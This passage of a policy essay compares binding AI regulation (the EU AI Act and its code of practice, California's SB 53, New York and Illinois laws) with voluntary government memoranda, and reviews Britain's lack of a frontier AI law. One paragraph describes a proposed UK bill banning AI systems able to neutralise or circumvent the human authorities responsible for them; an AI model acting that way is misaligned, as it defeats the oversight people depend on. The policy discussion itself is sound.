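Laws survive elections better than memoranda do. A new governor of California cannot drop SB 53 by ignoring it, although a new attorney general could decline to enforce it. The greater threat comes from the federal government, because SB 53 gives way to federal law and to the terms of a federal contract where the two strictly conflict. A developer that sells to the Pentagon could therefore be exempt from part of SB 53 under its contract. Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at Wiley, point out that New York's separate standard is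 in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state laws with a single federal standard.

#### Foreign companies

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and a provider outside the EU has to appoint a representative inside it. New York's law covers models that operate in the state, even in part. A government with a large market can therefore set conditions for companies based elsewhere.

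Regulators of smaller markets have less leverage over developers, and even a large market cannot stop another government from giving developers a conflicting order. If the White House forbade a developer to share a model with the European Commission, which it has not done, the company would have to risk either a European fine or American penalties.

### A voluntary code inside a binding law

The EU combines binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act sets general duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission received in July 2025, describes in detail how companies can fulfil them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

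Companies can choose whether to sign, but they can't choose whether the Act applies to them. Signing changes three things in practice.

A company that signs the code can point to it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by some other adequate method, and the Commission has said that such companies may receive more requests for information.

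The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", but signatories agree to report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for some other kinds of serious harm. They also agree to send the AI Office a risk report on each model with systemic risk, and to use independent evaluators in most cases. These commitments are far more specific than anything OpenAI or Anthropic signed in London.

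Finally, a signatory may receive a smaller fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments a company made in a code when setting the amount. But signing does not make a company immune and, unlike following an official European standard, does not create a legal presumption that the company complies.

More than two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the code in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its chief of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, particularly the copyright provisions, as harmful to innovation. No Chinese developer was on the list.

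Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice best shows how a memorandum differs from binding regulation. Meta must still document its models, follow copyright law and manage systemic risks in the EU, and it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. If it declined to sign a memorandum with Britain, it would take on no obligations.

The arrangement also included a legislative threat, since the Commission could have imposed common rules if the drafters had failed to finish an adequate code by 2 August 2025. Under the p × C rule, a company that refused to help write the code could not count on having no rules at all. Critics can reply that the companies used their place in the drafting to soften the code. That may be true, but the companies had to argue their case in a process that included civil society groups and academics, whereas Anthropic could comment on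 Australia's draft expectations in private.

### How the laws have performed so far

Binding law has had little practical effect so far. A fair comparison would judge both laws and memoranda by what they have achieved, not laws by what they require.

Legislators can delay or weaken a binding law, much as ministers can let a memorandum lapse, but they have to do it in public and by a vote. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties on general-purpose models kept their dates, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New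 York delayed its AI law and cut the penalties by 90% before any company had to comply.

**Enforcement.** No company appears to have paid a penalty under the frontier-model rules in any of the four laws. This is weak evidence against the laws, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

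California's law has been in force for less than a year and has already led to a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework. The attorney general does not seem to have filed a public lawsuit. The group could make the allegation only because the law required OpenAI to publish a framework and follow it. But only the attorney general can sue, and critics can't force him to.

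A threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes a worse measure over time. Developers use more computing every year, so a threshold that once caught only the largest models will catch ordinary ones. They also learn to train capable models with less, so a dangerous model might fall below the threshold. The European threshold is easier to correct, because the Commission can amend it and can designate models that fall below it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

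California sends incident reports to an emergency services office, Illinois to its emergency management agency, and New York to a new office inside its financial regulator. None of these bodies specializes in AI. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, which gives the regulators an income that doesn't depend on the yearly budget. Illinois also needs auditors who understand frontier models, and few exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time the field has to build that expertise before audits begin in 2028 at about a year and a half, and it is unclear whether that will be enough.

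Companies have delayed products in Europe and blamed its laws. In June 2024 Apple announced it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of EU competition rules, and European iPhone users received them the following April. A few weeks after Apple's announcement, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Both decisions stemmed mainly from disputes over competition and data protection law rather than AI-specific law.

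Strict AI rules could therefore delay some models, but these cases do not show that the AI Act's rules on models have done so. Customers can also lose access to a model without any such law, as they did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5.

### Britain: memoranda without a frontier AI law

The UK has at least seven memoranda with AI companies but no law aimed at frontier developers, although the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, Labour said in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, that it would seek to establish appropriate requirements.

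The government then published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, the part of its policy that companies liked, while the consultation on the bill was delayed. In a UK Parliament transcript, a witness describes the government's public position on AI as "uncritical and deregulatory", with big ambitions for adoption and little action on risks.

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, has not changed this, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

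Four days later the government announced a suite of measures, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan (2026) made the case for them in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. He has no legal power to enforce that advice.

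The government is considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before the House of Lords, could help it learn of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services. Such a duty would not have revealed the Medicare intrusion any earlier, because Services Australia learned of it only from OpenAI.

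The strongest official call for a law came from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which questioned Google, Microsoft, Meta and Narayan. On 14 September 2026 it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators had told the committee that they needed more money and more powers. The deadline for the government's reply has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

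The committee asked for a law covering more than frontier AI because it was concerned with human rights, which a small company's software can violate as easily as OpenAI's. Even a perfect memorandum with every frontier developer would not address violations by smaller companies' software.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the Commons in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit, drafted the bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that it would prohibit any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the human authorities responsible. The bill would also restrict the inputs needed to build such a system.

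Defining the system by what it can do avoids relying on a computing threshold that becomes outdated. But it would be hard to tell whether a model met this definition before someone built it, so the rules for inputs would matter a great deal. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Mondaq did not expect it to get much further, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

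Britain has done well in some respects without a law. Its AI Security Institute has tested more frontier models than most regulators will see for years, and ITPro reports that it again receives major American models before release. British readers can also use the safety frameworks and model reports that companies publish under California's SB 53. But Britain depends on other governments for both the early access and the published documents. It regained early access when the White House changed its position, and California's legislators could change SB 53 without consulting Britain.

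### Tasks for a memorandum, tasks for a law

A memorandum works well when both sides want the same thing and failure would do the public little harm. Microsoft's planned research with Australia into emotional dependency on chatbots is a good example, because a law could force the company to hand over data but could not make it think hard about the results. Memoranda also suit staff exchanges, studies of AI's economic effects and small trials in public services, as long as competitors can bid for any later contract. They are also useful when a government knows too little to write sensible rules, or needs to begin testing before a legislature can act.

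A law is necessary when the company's interest and the public's are likely to diverge, which is usually when something has gone wrong. A voluntary promise is weakest when a company has just discovered an embarrassing incident, because the company then has the strongest reason to delay reporting it. A law is also necessary for companies that refuse to sign anything. A government that wants to be able to stop or withdraw a dangerous model needs a legal power to do so, and it is better to define that power in advance than to improvise it in a crisis, as the United States did with Fable 5.

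The definitions have to be broader than those in the American laws. A duty to report unauthorised access to someone else's systems, for example, would cover the incidents at both Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Australia's announced regime could include such a duty, but no text is public.

Testing AI models needs both regulation and memoranda. A law can require every developer to give an institute access to a new model and require the institute to publish which models it received. But a statute is poorly suited to details that change with each model, such as which safeguards the company should remove, how testers will log in and how to protect unreleased products. The institute and the company can settle these in a testing agreement. The EU's code similarly fills in the details of a law for a whole industry.

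Legislators can also give a private agreement legal weight, but this needs more care. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. SB 315, which became law in July, was a different bill.

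The idea has some merit because it would reward a company for accepting serious testing and spare it from answering to several regulators on the same point. But an injured person could lose a claim partly because of an agreement that officials negotiated in private and might never publish. If a government wants to give a memorandum that effect, its law should list the terms the memorandum must contain, require its publication, and end the protection when the company breaks the agreement.
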